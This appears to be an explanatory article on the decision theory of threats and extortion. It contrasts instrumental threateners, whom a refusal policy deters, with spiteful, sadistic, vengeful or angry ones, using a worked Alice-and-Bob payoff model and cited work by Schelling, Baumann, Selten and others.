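# Threateners who gain from harm itself and are not deterred by refusal

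## Why refusing threats is expected to prevent them

A threat is an announcement that one party will harm another unless the other meets a demand. Kidnappers who demand ransom, blackmailers, and states that issue ultimatums all make threats. Extortion is the use of such threats to get something from people. The standard advice to anyone who might face extortion is never to give in, and many governments say publicly that they will not negotiate over hostages. The reasoning is that someone who makes threats to get what they demand has no reason to threaten a person who will never give in. Economists and strategists worked this out for kidnapping and nuclear diplomacy. Decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose, have since extended it to agents who can predict one another.

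The advice to refuse threats assumes that the threatener wants the target to comply. A policy of refusal could therefore fail against people who want the harm itself, who strike out of anger or by mistake, or who gain when the target refuses. To see why, it helps to look first at how refusal works against other threateners.

### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann gives an example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice, the threatener, and Bob, the target, own $10,000 each and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

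In a companion piece, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann describes such an encounter as a game with three moves and four possible endings. The threatener first decides whether to make a threat. If they do, the target either concedes, by handing over what the threatener asks for, or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the harm or does not.

| Ending | Alice has | Bob has |
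|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob concedes | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

In the table, the threatener gains G ($1,000) from a concession, and the target loses D (also $1,000) by conceding. If the threat is carried out, the target loses H ($10,000) and the threatener loses c ($500). G and D are equal only because Alice asks for money. If she demanded a public confession instead, the target might lose far more than she would gain.

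Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* uses nearly the same tree and lists the conditions it must meet to depict extortion. The threatener must do best when the target concedes, and must do worse by carrying out the harm than by backing down or never starting. Conceding must leave the target worse off than if nothing had happened. Carrying out the harm must do so too, which distinguishes extortion from ordinary haggling, where each side only threatens to walk away. Armstrong adds that people often disagree about what "nothing happening" would have been. A photographer who stalks an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures is a blackmailer. If the couple wandered into a shot he was taking anyway, his fee for suppressing it looks more like the price of a service. The baseline is clear for Alice and Bob, since both keep their $10,000 if there is no threat.

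How promising is Alice's threat? Baumann suggests three ratios.

- The threatener's possible gain against her possible loss, G/c, is 2 in the example. If the button cost Alice $5,000 it would be 0.2, and the attempt would be much less plausible.
- The target's loss from conceding against the further loss he risks by refusing, D/(H − D), is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11. A demand for $10 would push it down to 0.001, and Bob might well pay to be rid of the problem. A demand for $9,000 would push it up to 9.
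- The harm to the target against its cost to the threatener, H/c, is 20. If the button also wiped out everything Alice owned, it would be 1 and her threat would lack credibility.

His rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second is below 1 and the third is above 1. He doesn't prove this, but it shows where a target might push back. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself, and he is certain to use it if she uses hers. Pressing her button would then cost Alice $2,500 in all. The first ratio would fall from 2 to 0.4, and the third from 20 to 4.4.

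A refusal policy works differently. It leaves all four quantities where they were and removes Alice's prospect of ever collecting G.

### Why a single refusal comes too late

Once Bob has refused, Alice must decide whether to carry out her threat, which would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) took the distinctive feature of such threats to be that the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, either before the event or after it. Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, likewise saw a built-in implausibility in threats, because they are costly or irrational to carry out. If Bob could be sure that the $500 would deter Alice, he could refuse at no risk.

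The target of a threat usually can't be sure it's a bluff, because threateners work hard to create doubt. Schelling describes how a threatener can stake her reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party, or delegate to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. Ellsberg adds that she can appear irrational or actually be irrational.

The economist Reinhard Selten built that last possibility into a model of kidnapping in 1976. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends it. The kidnapper names a ransom and the family makes an offer. With some probability the kidnapper then kills the hostage against his own interest. That probability rises linearly from zero if the family offers the full ransom to a maximum, *a*, if it offers nothing. Otherwise he chooses rationally, and in Selten's version he always releases the hostage, because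 killing gains him nothing and brings a heavier penalty if the police catch him. Leaving aside the chance of capture, the highest ransom the family will pay in full is *a*/(1 + *a*) times its loss if the hostage dies. With *a* at 0.25 the kidnapper can get a fifth of that loss. With *a* at zero he can get nothing, because all of his bargaining power comes from the chance that he will act against his own interest.

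If Bob has already received the threat and thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice presses, refusing costs him $5,000 on average and conceding costs him $1,000. Anyone who knows that he reasons this way, case by case, can expect to gain by threatening him. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best to announce beforehand no longer looks best when the moment comes. *Time Inconsistency* (Mankiw, 2006) uses hostage-taking as its plainest example. A government's announcement that it will not negotiate has little effect by itself, because terrorists know that the government will be strongly tempted to make some concession once they hold hostages. To deter what Mankiw calls "rational terrorists", the government has to give up its discretion and bind itself to a rule.

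Schelling makes the same point about timing. A target should show obstinacy before the threatener commits herself, since it does no good to be "incredulous, or out of town" when the committed threat arrives. If Bob refuses only after Alice has made her threat, he is left hoping that she backs down. A refusal policy is a standing disposition, which others know of or can predict, never to concede. It can affect Alice's earlier decision about whether to threaten Bob at all.

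Targets can make a policy of refusal believable in several ways. They can announce it publicly, so that by conceding they would lose credibility as well as the money. Baumann cites the United States' stated policy on ransom demands from terrorists. Such an announcement deliberately increases what the target would lose by conceding. That loss is often larger than the sum demanded anyway, because a concession invites other people to try. This matters most to a target with many potential threateners. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares such a target to a government that does not negotiate with terrorists. A target can also make concession impossible. Schelling floated the perhaps impractical idea of a law that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to collect from.

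Functional decision theory (FDT) leads to the same policy without an announcement or a binding rule. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) define a rational agent as one who asks which output of her decision procedure leads to the best outcome. In older theories, she asks this only about the single physical act. The difference matters when somebody else has predicted the procedure's output. In their example, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing herself and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent wires her $1,000. The blackmailer predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. An agent who considers only what her act will now cause pays, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, and the blackmailer therefore targets her. An agent who follows FDT reasons that the blackmailer will have foreseen a refusal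 and sent no letter, so she refuses and is not blackmailed. She would refuse even if a letter had arrived. FDT still recommends refusing if the blackmailer makes a few errors. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000. The losses are equal at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that FDT recommends paying. The theory is contested. Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic, traces it to the idea that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent who has it. Someone who rejects that standard can still hold that an agent who has received the letter should pay.

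### The argument in four premises

Stripped of its settings, the case for a refusal policy comes to this:

1. The threatener can foresee the refusal.
2. The threatener gains only from a concession.
3. Carrying out the harm costs the threatener something on balance.
4. The threatener acts on these incentives.

Therefore the threatener makes no threat.

Suppose all four hold for Alice. She knows that Bob will refuse, so she can't get the $1,000, and she has nothing else to gain. She can back down and keep her $10,000, or press and be left with $9,500. At best, a threat leaves her where she started. This gives her no reason to threaten, but no reason to abstain either, since she loses nothing in the table by making an empty threat. For simplicity, Baumann leaves out the downsides of making a threat, such as preparation time and damage to reputation. Any such downside, however small, gives Alice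 a reason not to threaten. She has a stronger reason if she would have to commit to pressing in order to be taken seriously, because threatening Bob would then be certain to lose her $500.

Premise 1 has to mean that Bob has settled on refusal before Alice commits herself, and that she knows it. Baumann's example of two agents who can read each other's source code shows why this order matters. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but Baumann finds it just as plausible that she verifiably commits herself to carrying out the harm, and that the target foresees this and concedes. He sees no obvious solution, and Schelling warns that if both sides commit themselves, both lose. If premise 1 holds in this sense, whether the policy works depends on the other three premises.

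Premise 2 fails if Alice gains from Bob's ruin. She might be spiteful and want his wishes frustrated, or vengeful and want to hurt him for a wrong she believes he did. She might also be sadistic. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) describes sadism as a genuine preference for more suffering, at least under some conditions. The premise also fails if she merely enjoys frightening him, because she then gains just from announcing the threat.

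Premise 2 can fail even if she doesn't care about Bob, because a refusal can be useful to her. Carrying out a threat makes her next one more credible. Baumann notes that members of the mafia may gain respect and authority this way, though he expects such effects to hurt the threatener in most cases. A kidnapper may also kill to avoid capture. Schelling describes one who would like to free his prisoner, but neither of them can find a way to guarantee the prisoner's silence. Similarly, Iqbal and colleagues find that in Selten's game, release may stop being the kidnapper's best choice if capture is more likely after a release than after a killing.

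Premise 3 fails when such gains outweigh the cost of carrying out the harm. Suppose Alice must pay $500 to press a button that ruins Bob. If ruining him is worth $100 to her, she still loses by pressing it, and foreseeing a refusal still gives her a reason not to press it. If it is worth $2,000 to her, she is better off pressing than backing down. Both of Baumann's ratios that divide by c apply only when pressing leaves the threatener worse off, so they don't apply to Alice in the second case.

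Premise 4 fails if Alice presses in a rage, knowing she will lose more than she gains, or if she misjudges how much she will lose. The kidnapper in Selten's model is an example when he kills against his own interest. Ellsberg's example of a threatener who did not have to feign irrationality was Hitler.

Threats are also easier to believe when premise 3 or 4 fails. If all four premises hold for Alice, she has to persuade Bob that she would throw away $500 for nothing, and he has good reason to doubt it. If she hates him or cannot control her temper, she has much less persuading to do. Schelling noted in passing that a threatener may pretend that her desire for revenge outweighs the damage to herself, but he thought this option was "most readily available to the truly revengeful".

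## Motives that make a threatener indifferent to refusal

The four premises describe Alice as an instrumental threatener. She wants only the $1,000, and pressing the button would only make her worse off. A harm-valuing threatener gets something of value from the harm itself. A refusal makes no difference to some of these people, but others had no wish to harm anyone until the target refused, so calling them all malicious would obscure how they differ.

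### Spite and its three forms

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé et al., 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". An agent with an intrinsic motive wants something for its own sake. A shopkeeper who cuts his prices to win a rival's customers frustrates the rival, but he isn't spiteful if he only wants the customers. He is spiteful if he keeps selling at a loss because he likes the thought of the rival going under.

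Macé and colleagues give three examples of spite:

- Generalized spite is a wish to frustrate other agents' preferences whoever they are. A man who slashes strangers' tyres because the strangers need their cars has it.
- Vengefulness, or retributivism, is a wish to harm those who seem to have done one wrong or broken some norm. A dismissed clerk who wipes his old employer's files may have it.
- Group-specific spite is a wish to harm people associated with a particular group. A man who burns down a shop because of the owner's religion has it.

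The condition in the definition matters for threats because refusing a vengeful person's demand could satisfy it. She can be perfectly kind to everyone who has not crossed her, and her spite may lie dormant until somebody does something she counts as a wrong.

Macé and colleagues distinguish vengefulness from punishment by motive. A landlord who evicts one tenant so that the others pay on time is punishing for instrumental reasons, and would have no reason to do it if the other tenants could never find out, whereas a vengeful landlord would still want to. Macé and colleagues quote a review by psychologists which suggests that much human revenge is vengeful in this sense, since people fit its severity to the offence more than to what would deter another one. Vengefulness may well have evolved because it deters, but a vengeful person need not be thinking about deterrence.

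### Violated preferences and felt suffering

Buhler defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, either in general or in a given context. This is broader than the usual definitions in psychology because it doesn't require pleasure. Someone who wants a murderer to suffer in prison, and merely finds it fair when he does, counts as a sadist. Buhler calls this retributive sadism. It overlaps with vengefulness, though an avenger might be satisfied with a painless killing and a retributive sadist would not.

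In a companion essay, *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler writes that spite, taken literally, is to sadism what preference utilitarianism is to hedonistic utilitarianism. Preference utilitarians judge an outcome by how far it gives people what they want, and hedonistic utilitarians judge it by how people feel. Similarly, a spiteful agent wants a preference violated, whether or not the victim feels anything, while a sadist wants the victim to suffer. If a dying man asked his heir to burn his letters, a spiteful heir could be satisfied by publishing them after the funeral, but a sadistic heir would have to tell him the plan before he died.

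The motives often occur together. Buhler gives the example of someone who eats more meat, and talks about how good it is, in order to upset a vegetarian, which he calls spiteful sadism. Violating the vegetarian's principle is only a means to cause upset, so it isn't spite on a strict reading of Macé and colleagues' definition. Buhler reads the word "intrinsically" loosely so that the behaviour counts as both spite and sadism. He suspects that most human behaviour that looks spiteful is of this sort, because people rarely thwart someone without caring how that person feels about it.

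Buhler lists four situations in which it seems unusually likely that a sadist isn't spiteful. In the first, the sadist hurts people who consent, and their consent doesn't spoil it for him. This is the clearest of the four, since he violates no preference. In the second, he inflicts physical pain but not psychological pain. This is weaker evidence, because the victim of a beating nearly always wants it to stop, and a spiteful attacker could be motivated by frustrating that wish. In the third, he leaves alone anything he believes to have preferences but no feelings, for which Buhler suggests plants and voice assistants. In the fourth, he insists on watching or on some other proof that the victim suffered, when a spiteful person would be content to know that the victim didn't get what he wanted.

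Whether a threatener is spiteful or sadistic affects what she gets from each of the target's possible answers. Suppose Alice demands a public confession that Bob would hate to make. If she is spiteful and he concedes, she gets the confession and also frustrates his wish not to make it. If she is sadistic, she gains something beyond the confession only if it hurts him. A sadist who needs proof of suffering also depends on what she can see or find out, which Bob may partly control.

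### Anger, side benefits and error

A threatener can also carry out a refused threat without any standing wish to harm people. The most common reason is probably anger at the refusal. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, treat anger as a product of frustration. They define a player's frustration as the payoff she expected at the outset minus the best payoff she can still expect, or zero if she can close the gap. In Battigalli's lecture slides *Threats and Anger* (2020), the frustrated player values the other player's losses in proportion to how much she blames him for her frustration.

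Suppose Alice was certain that Bob would pay, so his refusal leaves her $1,000 short of what she expected. Say this much frustration makes every dollar Bob loses worth 20 cents to her. His $10,000 loss is then worth $2,000 to her, so she presses. Now suppose she had thought there was only a one in ten chance that he would pay, and had planned to back down if he refused. Her frustration is then $100, each dollar he loses is worth 2 cents to her, and his whole loss is worth only $200, so she doesn't press and keeps her $500. If she had been certain that he would refuse, she would feel no frustration at all. Battigalli and colleagues quote the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz on people who never expected to reach their goals: "Their hopes are not dashed if they have no hopes."

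An angry threatener's choice of victim depends on whom she blames, and Battigalli and colleagues model three possibilities. In the first, simple anger, she turns on anyone within reach, so a kidnapper refused by a government may hurt the hostage, who had no part in the refusal. In the second, she blames only the people whose behaviour caused her frustration, and in the third, only those who meant to cause it. Under the third, a target who can't pay should anger her less than one who refuses to. Battigalli adds that people become less aggressive if they have to wait before a strike that would also leave them worse off, which is a practical difference between anger and a grudge.

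Recalibrational theory explains anger without requiring surprise. It treats anger as a response to signs that another person gives one's welfare too little weight against his own. *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* tests this theory, which predicts more anger when the offence harms the angry person a lot, when the offender gains little by it, and when he does it deliberately. A refusal is deliberate, so on this account Alice could be furious at one she had fully expected, especially if she had asked for something easy for Bob to give and precious to her, such as an apology. *Aggression and Helping as Responses to Same-Sex and Opposite-Sex Rejection* uses the same theory to explain how anger might help her. By harming the person who rejected her, she may get him to take her welfare more seriously. Battigalli concedes that perceived unfairness can also cause anger, and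 says it is often hard to tell apart from disappointed expectations.

Threateners may also carry out a threat for its side benefits. A hijacker may want press coverage, a suicide bomber may want to be remembered as a martyr, and a junior gang member may want the respect of older members. Kidnappers can gain publicity even when a government refuses their demand. None of these people needs to care whether the victim suffers or has his preferences frustrated, and they would get the same reward another way if they had an equally good option. Macé and colleagues similarly list excessive concern for honour or status separately from spite among the motives that could make conflict worse.

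Some threateners gain nothing from the harm but do it anyway. Alice may think that the button costs $5 to press but be too drunk to care, or she may be the sort of person who does whatever she has said she will do. Selten's kidnapper doesn't belong in this group, because he behaves like an angry man and becomes more likely to kill the less the family offers. Someone who is merely clumsy with a gun is equally dangerous whatever the family offers.

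### Two questions about each motive

We can sort these motives by asking two questions. Would the threatener do the harm if she had made no demand? Does the refusal itself create or increase her wish to do it? In the table, "yes" to the first question means that she would do the harm if she had the chance and the downsides for her were small enough.

| Motive | What she gets from the harm | Would she do it without a demand? | Does refusal create or increase the wish? |
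|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental, for comparison | Nothing | No | No |
| Generalized spite | A frustrated preference, whoever's it is | Yes | No |
| Group-specific spite | Harm to a member of the group | Yes | No |
| Sadism | Felt suffering | Yes, if its conditions hold | Only if she thinks that refusers deserve to suffer |
| Vengefulness over an earlier wrong | Harm to the wrongdoer | Yes | Yes, if she counts the refusal as a further wrong |
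| Vengefulness over the refusal | Harm to the refuser | No | Yes |
| Anger at the refusal | A blow at whomever she blames | No | Yes, especially if she expected a concession |
| Publicity or martyrdom | Attention, or a lasting name | Often | Usually not |
| Standing among peers | Respect | Sometimes | Yes, if backing down would shame her |
| Error or indifference | Nothing | Sometimes | No |

A threatener with generalized or group-specific spite wanted to do harm before she demanded anything. The target's refusal neither removes nor strengthens that wish. The same is true of a sadist who doesn't care whether her victims deserve to suffer.

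Anger and vengefulness are different because refusal can make things worse. Suppose Alice has nothing against Bob and would never have pressed the button unprompted. She asks him for $1,000, and he refuses. Now she wants to ruin him enough to pay $500 to do it. Bob loses $10,000, when conceding would have cost him $1,000. Buhler mentions a real case of similar revenge, Marvin Heemeyer's bulldozer rampage after he lost a zoning dispute, though Buhler's account doesn't include a threat.

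If Bob's refusal is a known policy, it matters a good deal whether Alice is motivated by anger or vengefulness. If anger comes from disappointed expectations, the policy makes it less likely, since Alice won't be disappointed by a refusal she expected. Vengefulness depends on what she thinks Bob has done to her. If she believes he owes her the money, she will still see an expected refusal as a wrong, and announcing the policy may only make her feel wronged sooner. Under recalibrational theory, anger is closer to vengefulness in this respect, because Alice could take a policy of never giving way to mean that her welfare doesn't count.

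Standing among peers also gets a "yes" in the last column, but this motive depends on an audience. If the target refuses in private and lets the threatener back down unnoticed, the threatener loses much of the reason to strike, though privacy doesn't help when the motive is a grudge.

### A gang, a zealot and a tormentor

Some threateners are easy to misclassify. A gang that collects protection money might beat a shopkeeper half to death over a missed payment because it wants the other shopkeepers to hear about it. The beating looks like spite because it causes the gang more trouble than the payment was worth, but the gang would gain nothing by beating him in secret and would lose by beating people who pay. The gang illustrates Buhler's objection to a statement in a questionnaire on sadistic impulses, about having humiliated others to keep them in line. He argues that people could agree with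 it for reasons that have nothing to do with sadism.

The shopkeeper's refusal gives the gang a new reason to hurt him, but beating him is worthwhile only because other shopkeepers may give in. If the gang knew that all of them would refuse, its reputation for violence would no longer bring in payments. A refusal policy can therefore work against the gang if enough targets share it, although the first to adopt it may be beaten. It would not work against a member who volunteers to carry out the beatings because he enjoys them, and a gang may well include both members like him and members who do it for the money.

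A zealot who tells a heretic to recant or burn, and sincerely believes that heretics deserve to burn, is harder to classify. Buhler counts the public tortures of the Spanish Inquisition as a tribal or retributive form of sadism. A zealot who wants only the heretic's death, and doesn't mind how, is vengeful but not sadistic. In either case, the effect of a refusal depends on whether he thinks recanting removes the guilt. If he does, he stops wanting the punishment once the heretic recants, and a refusal confirms that the heretic deserves it. If he thinks the guilt is permanent, he wants the burning whatever the heretic answers. The heretic then can't learn from the demand how to escape, and the zealot may be making it for the crowd. His satisfaction afterwards doesn't show whether he is sadistic or vengeful, because people can feel satisfied at having done justice as well as at having caused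 pain.

The last case is a tormentor whose pleasure depends on how the victim reacts. A thought experiment from an online debate about functional decision theory shows how a target might exploit this. An emperor loves to watch his pet bear chase and kill people, and he has put a captive in the forest. If she runs, she has a 25% chance of tiring the bear out and escaping. People who don't run spoil the bear's training, so the emperor would rather not release it on them. The captive shouts that she will stand still and bare her throat. The emperor, who reads faces with 99% accuracy, decides from her face that she is bluffing and opens the cage.

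If the emperor predicts both runners and people who would stand still with equal accuracy, someone who would stand still meets the bear only 1% of the time and survives the other 99%. Someone who would run survives about 26% of the time. Functional decision theory therefore recommends standing still, even when the bear is already on its way. Critics object, as they do about the blackmail letter, that running now offers a 25% chance of survival and standing still offers none. Whoever is right about that last moment, a captive whom the emperor correctly expects to stand still is safe, because he would gain nothing by sending the bear after her.

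The emperor makes no demand for the captive to refuse, but she does refuse to perform. He may enjoy the chase rather than her terror, so he isn't clearly a sadist. Buhler similarly says that the audience at a bullfight may simply lack empathy for the bull and like watching something impressive.

The target of a human tormentor decides separately whether to concede and whether to react. Bob can refuse in a rage, which may be just what the tormentor wanted, or he can pay up with a shrug. Siamro and Jordan (2025), in *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, describe affective sadism, a tendency to take pleasure in making upset people more upset and in spoiling the mood of happy ones. They had expected these to be two separate traits, but largely the same people did both. A target who hides his distress behind good cheer may therefore only give such a person something else to spoil. Flat indifference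 is probably the response most likely to deprive the tormentor of his reward.

A target's show of indifference won't stop every sadist. Siamro and Jordan distinguish affective sadism from everyday sadism, a disposition to enjoy causing suffering, and say that people high in everyday sadism tend to attack whether the target looks distressed or happy. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*, reports an experiment in which sadists turned up the noise blasts on an innocent opponent after learning that he wouldn't fight back. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* found, however, that sadists enjoyed aggression only to the extent that they believed it had made the target suffer. They can believe this without seeing any distress, since anyone who blasts loud noise into another person's ears can assume that it hurts, however calm the person looks.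 Hiding distress is therefore more useful against someone who taunts than against someone who burns or beats the target.

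## When refusal deters and when conceding helps

How a harm-valuing threatener responds to refusal depends on how much the harm is worth to her compared with what she must give up to cause it. Two people with the same grudge against Bob can react differently when he refuses them, because one would give up a month's wages to ruin him and the other would give up almost nothing.

The game with Alice's button can show this if we add v, the value of the harm to the threatener. For Alice, v is the most she would pay just to have Bob suffer the loss. Baumann's game in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* has no such term, so the calculations below are new and not his.

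In Baumann's version, the button wipes out whatever money Bob has, so he has less to lose once he has paid. Suppose instead that it destroys something else he owns, also worth $10,000. If the button is pressed, he then loses the same amount whether or not he has paid, like a blackmail victim whose photographs are published.

### How likely a concession has to be

Suppose Alice has committed herself to pressing the button if Bob refuses, perhaps through one of the contracts that Schelling describes. Let q be the probability, as she sees it, that Bob concedes. If he concedes, she gains G. If he refuses, she has to press, which costs her c and gives her v, so she loses c − v. On average she gains from making the threat if

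q × G > (1 − q) × (c − v)

which is the same as

q > (c − v) / (G + c − v).

Suppose G is $1,000 and c is $500. If Alice cares nothing about Bob's ruin, the chance that he concedes must be at least 500/1,500, or one in three, for her to press him. If his ruin is worth $300 to her, she loses only $200 when he refuses, and the chance need only be 200/1,200, or one in six.

| Value of the harm to Alice (v) | What she gets by pressing | Chance of a concession she needs |
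|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$500 | 33% |
| $300 | −$200 | 17% |
| $400 | −$100 | 9% |
| $490 | −$10 | 1% |
| $500 | $0 | 0% |
| $800 | +$300 | None: she gains even if Bob is certain to refuse |

Including v also changes Baumann's ratio of possible gain to possible loss. The ratio becomes G/(c − v), which is 2 when v is zero, 5 when v is $300 and 10 when v is $400. The chance of success Alice needs is 1/(1 + ratio), so Baumann's rule of thumb that the ratio should be above 1 means that a committed threatener should need less than an even chance.

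### When the harm is worth less than it costs

A threatener is weakly harm-valuing if v is below c, meaning that she values the harm, but at less than it costs her. Refusal still deters her. If Alice knows that Bob is certain to refuse, q is zero, and with v at $400 she loses $100 by committing to the threat.

Bob has less room for error, though. Suppose Alice thinks that one in twenty people with a refusal policy give in when threatened. If v is zero, threatening such a person loses her $425 on average, and if v is $400, it loses her $45. If v is $460, she gains $12 on average, so she makes the threat. The closer v is to c, the more reliably Bob has to refuse, and the more confident Alice has to be that he will. A government that refuses in public and occasionally pays in private might deter kidnappers who only want money, but not those who also have some desire to kill the hostage.

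If Alice hasn't committed herself, she will back down when Bob refuses, because pressing the button would still leave her $100 worse off. Her threat is then a bluff, but a more convincing one than an instrumental threatener could make. Bob knows how small her loss would be, and if his refusal makes her angry enough to value his ruin $101 more, she will press the button.

### When the harm is worth more than it costs

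If v is $800, pressing the button leaves Alice $300 better off. She is now strongly harm-valuing, and the inequality holds for any q. A refusal denies her the $1,000 but gives her no reason to leave Bob alone.

Why would she make a demand at all, when she gains by pressing anyway? Her possible gains are:

- $300 if she presses without making a demand, or if she makes one, Bob refuses and she presses
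- $1,000 if Bob pays and she spares him
- $1,300 if Bob pays and she presses anyway

For a threatener who gains from the harm itself, making a demand first can only add to her gains, unless the warning gives Bob time to call the police or put his property out of reach. If she expects him to refuse, the warning gains her nothing and may let him prevent the attack, so she does better to strike without warning. Bob's refusal policy would then prevent the threat but not the harm. Whether announcing her plan would count as a threat is a separate question.

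How much she values the harm also affects whether Bob could buy her off. When v is below $1,500, she would choose the $1,000 over the harm if she could have only one. Above $1,500, she would prefer the harm, so an offer to spare Bob for $1,000 would be a lie or a way of tormenting him. If v were $2,000, for example, she would need at least $1,500 to make up for not pressing.

Baumann suggests several defences against extortion, and which of them are useful depends on v. One is to hold resources that an extortionist can't take. Baumann argues that if Bob had a PhD instead of money, and Alice's button annulled the degree and erased his memory of the subject, she couldn't extort him because he would have nothing she wanted. That is right if Alice is an instrumental threatener, but if she strongly values harm, she wants him to lose the PhD and would press the button anyway.

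Baumann also points out that legal penalties make extortion riskier, and this defence can still work. Suppose Alice expects to pay an average of $400 in penalties if she presses. Her cost rises from $500 to $900, so pressing now loses her $100 and a refusal policy can deter her again. The penalty has to apply to carrying out the harm, because a penalty for making demands would only encourage her to skip the demand. Baumann also suggests hiding what one cares about, which may help because a threatener who doesn't know what would hurt Bob most may have to settle for a harm she values less.

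Strong harm-valuing doesn't require strong hatred, because v only has to exceed c. If the button cost $1 to press, a malicious impulse worth $2 would be enough. Extortion over the internet comes close to this, since publishing a private picture takes seconds and the offender's main risk is arrest.

Harm-valuing threateners may also choose bigger threats. Baumann notes that a bigger threat usually costs a threatener more, which limits what she will try. But if each dollar Bob loses costs Alice 5 cents and is worth 8 cents to her, as when v is $800, she gains more from a bigger button, whatever she demands.

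### Believing the threat and believing the promise

Every threat includes a promise to spare the target if he complies. Scholars of international relations call this promise coercive assurance, and the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* phrases it as "if you comply, I will not harm you." The threatener has to convince the target that she is willing to harm him and that she won't if he complies.

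It is hard to make a threat credible while also assuring the target that it will be spared if it complies. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that even severe and highly credible threats can fail when the target doesn't believe this assurance, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, the dilemma arises because the steps coercers take to make their threats more credible and more severe also undermine the assurance.

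For Alice, both halves depend on what she gets by pressing, which is v − c whether or not Bob has paid.

| Alice's motive | What she gets by pressing, after either answer | Her threat | Her promise to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental (v = $0) | −$500 | Hard to believe | Easy to believe |
| Weakly harm-valuing (v = $400) | −$100 | Easier to believe | Believable, with less to spare |
| Strongly harm-valuing (v = $800) | +$300 | Easy to believe | Hard to believe |

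Pressing would cost an instrumental Alice $500 whether or not Bob pays, so he has reason to doubt her threat and to trust her promise not to press once he has paid. If v is $800, Bob should believe her threat but doubt her promise, because she would gain $300 by pressing even after she has his $1,000.

This limits the usefulness of feigning a thirst for revenge. If Alice persuades Bob that she hates him a little, he may think that she would press the button and that paying her would still save him. But if she persuades him that she hates him enough to press it for its own sake, he has no reason to pay. The best-placed extortionist in this game is therefore someone who values the harm at slightly less than what she loses by causing it. She needs only a small extra incentive to carry out her threat, and a target who pays can still expect her to stop.

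So far v hasn't depended on Bob's answer, which fits a threatener who simply likes to see him suffer, but not one whom a refusal makes angry or vengeful. Suppose Bob's ruin is worth $2,000 to Alice after he refuses and nothing after he pays. He should then believe both her threat and her promise, and conceding would save him $9,000. Whether a known policy of refusal would deter her depends on why she values revenge. If revenge only makes up for the insult of being refused, she would be better off not asking, so expecting a refusal gives her a reason not to ask. If she would enjoy having an excuse to hurt him, the policy may encourage her to threaten him.

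To decide whether conceding would help, Bob has to compare two probabilities. Let p be the chance that Alice does the harm if he refuses, and s the chance that she does it if he concedes. Refusing costs him p × H on average, and conceding costs him D + s × H. He does better by conceding if

p − s > D / H.

With D at $1,000 and H at $10,000, paying is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of harm by more than ten percentage points. If Alice is instrumental and hasn't committed herself, p might be 5%. Paying can't reduce it by ten points, so Bob should refuse. If she is strongly harm-valuing and nothing restrains her, p and s are both close to 100% and his money is wasted. But if something made her keep her promise even one time in five, s would fall to 80%, and paying $1,000 would reduce Bob's expected loss from harm by about $2,000. If she were sure to keep it, he would be paying $1,000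 to avoid an almost certain loss of $10,000.

Conceding can therefore help most against a threatener who strongly values harm, provided that something makes her keep her promise. These calculations cover a single encounter and leave out the people a concession would encourage to make threats.

### What could make the promise hold

Conceding may help when the threatener can make repeated demands. Suppose Alice can demand $1,000 from Bob every month and has just received a payment. If she harms him now, she gains $300 and he never pays again. If she waits and the arrangement survives, next month she can collect another $1,000 and still gain $300 by harming him. She does better by waiting if she thinks the arrangement has more than a 300/1,300 chance of surviving, or about 23%.

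This protects Bob only while he keeps paying. After ten months he has handed over as much as the button would have destroyed, and if he runs out of money she no longer has a reason to wait. The arrangement also fails if both of them know which payment will be the last. She would press after that payment, so Bob has no reason to make it. The payment before it then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

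An audience of other targets could restrain Alice more cheaply. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* treats an assurance's credibility as depending on two things, power and a reputation for restraint. If other people would stop paying Alice after hearing that she had ruined a man who paid, losing one $1,000 payment would outweigh the $300 she gained from ruining him. This works only if her victims are willing to talk, and many blackmail victims pay so that nobody finds out.

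Alice and Bob could also make an enforceable exchange. She might deposit $400 with a third party, who would give it to Bob if she pressed the button. She would then lose $100 by pressing it, so he could trust her not to. Any payment between $300 and $10,000 would leave both of them better off, but they would struggle to find someone to enforce the deal, because no court will uphold a blackmailer's contract. States have more options, such as inspections and benefits delivered in stages. Pauly uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme to show that assurance can work.

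The most dependable concession is one that removes her means of doing the harm. If Bob's $1,000 buys the button itself, he doesn't have to trust her afterwards. The button is worth only $300 to her, so she should be willing to sell. A kidnapper makes this kind of exchange when he hands over the hostage for the ransom. The exchange can't work the same way for a secret or a digital picture, because the seller can keep a copy.

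### Sadistic online extortion

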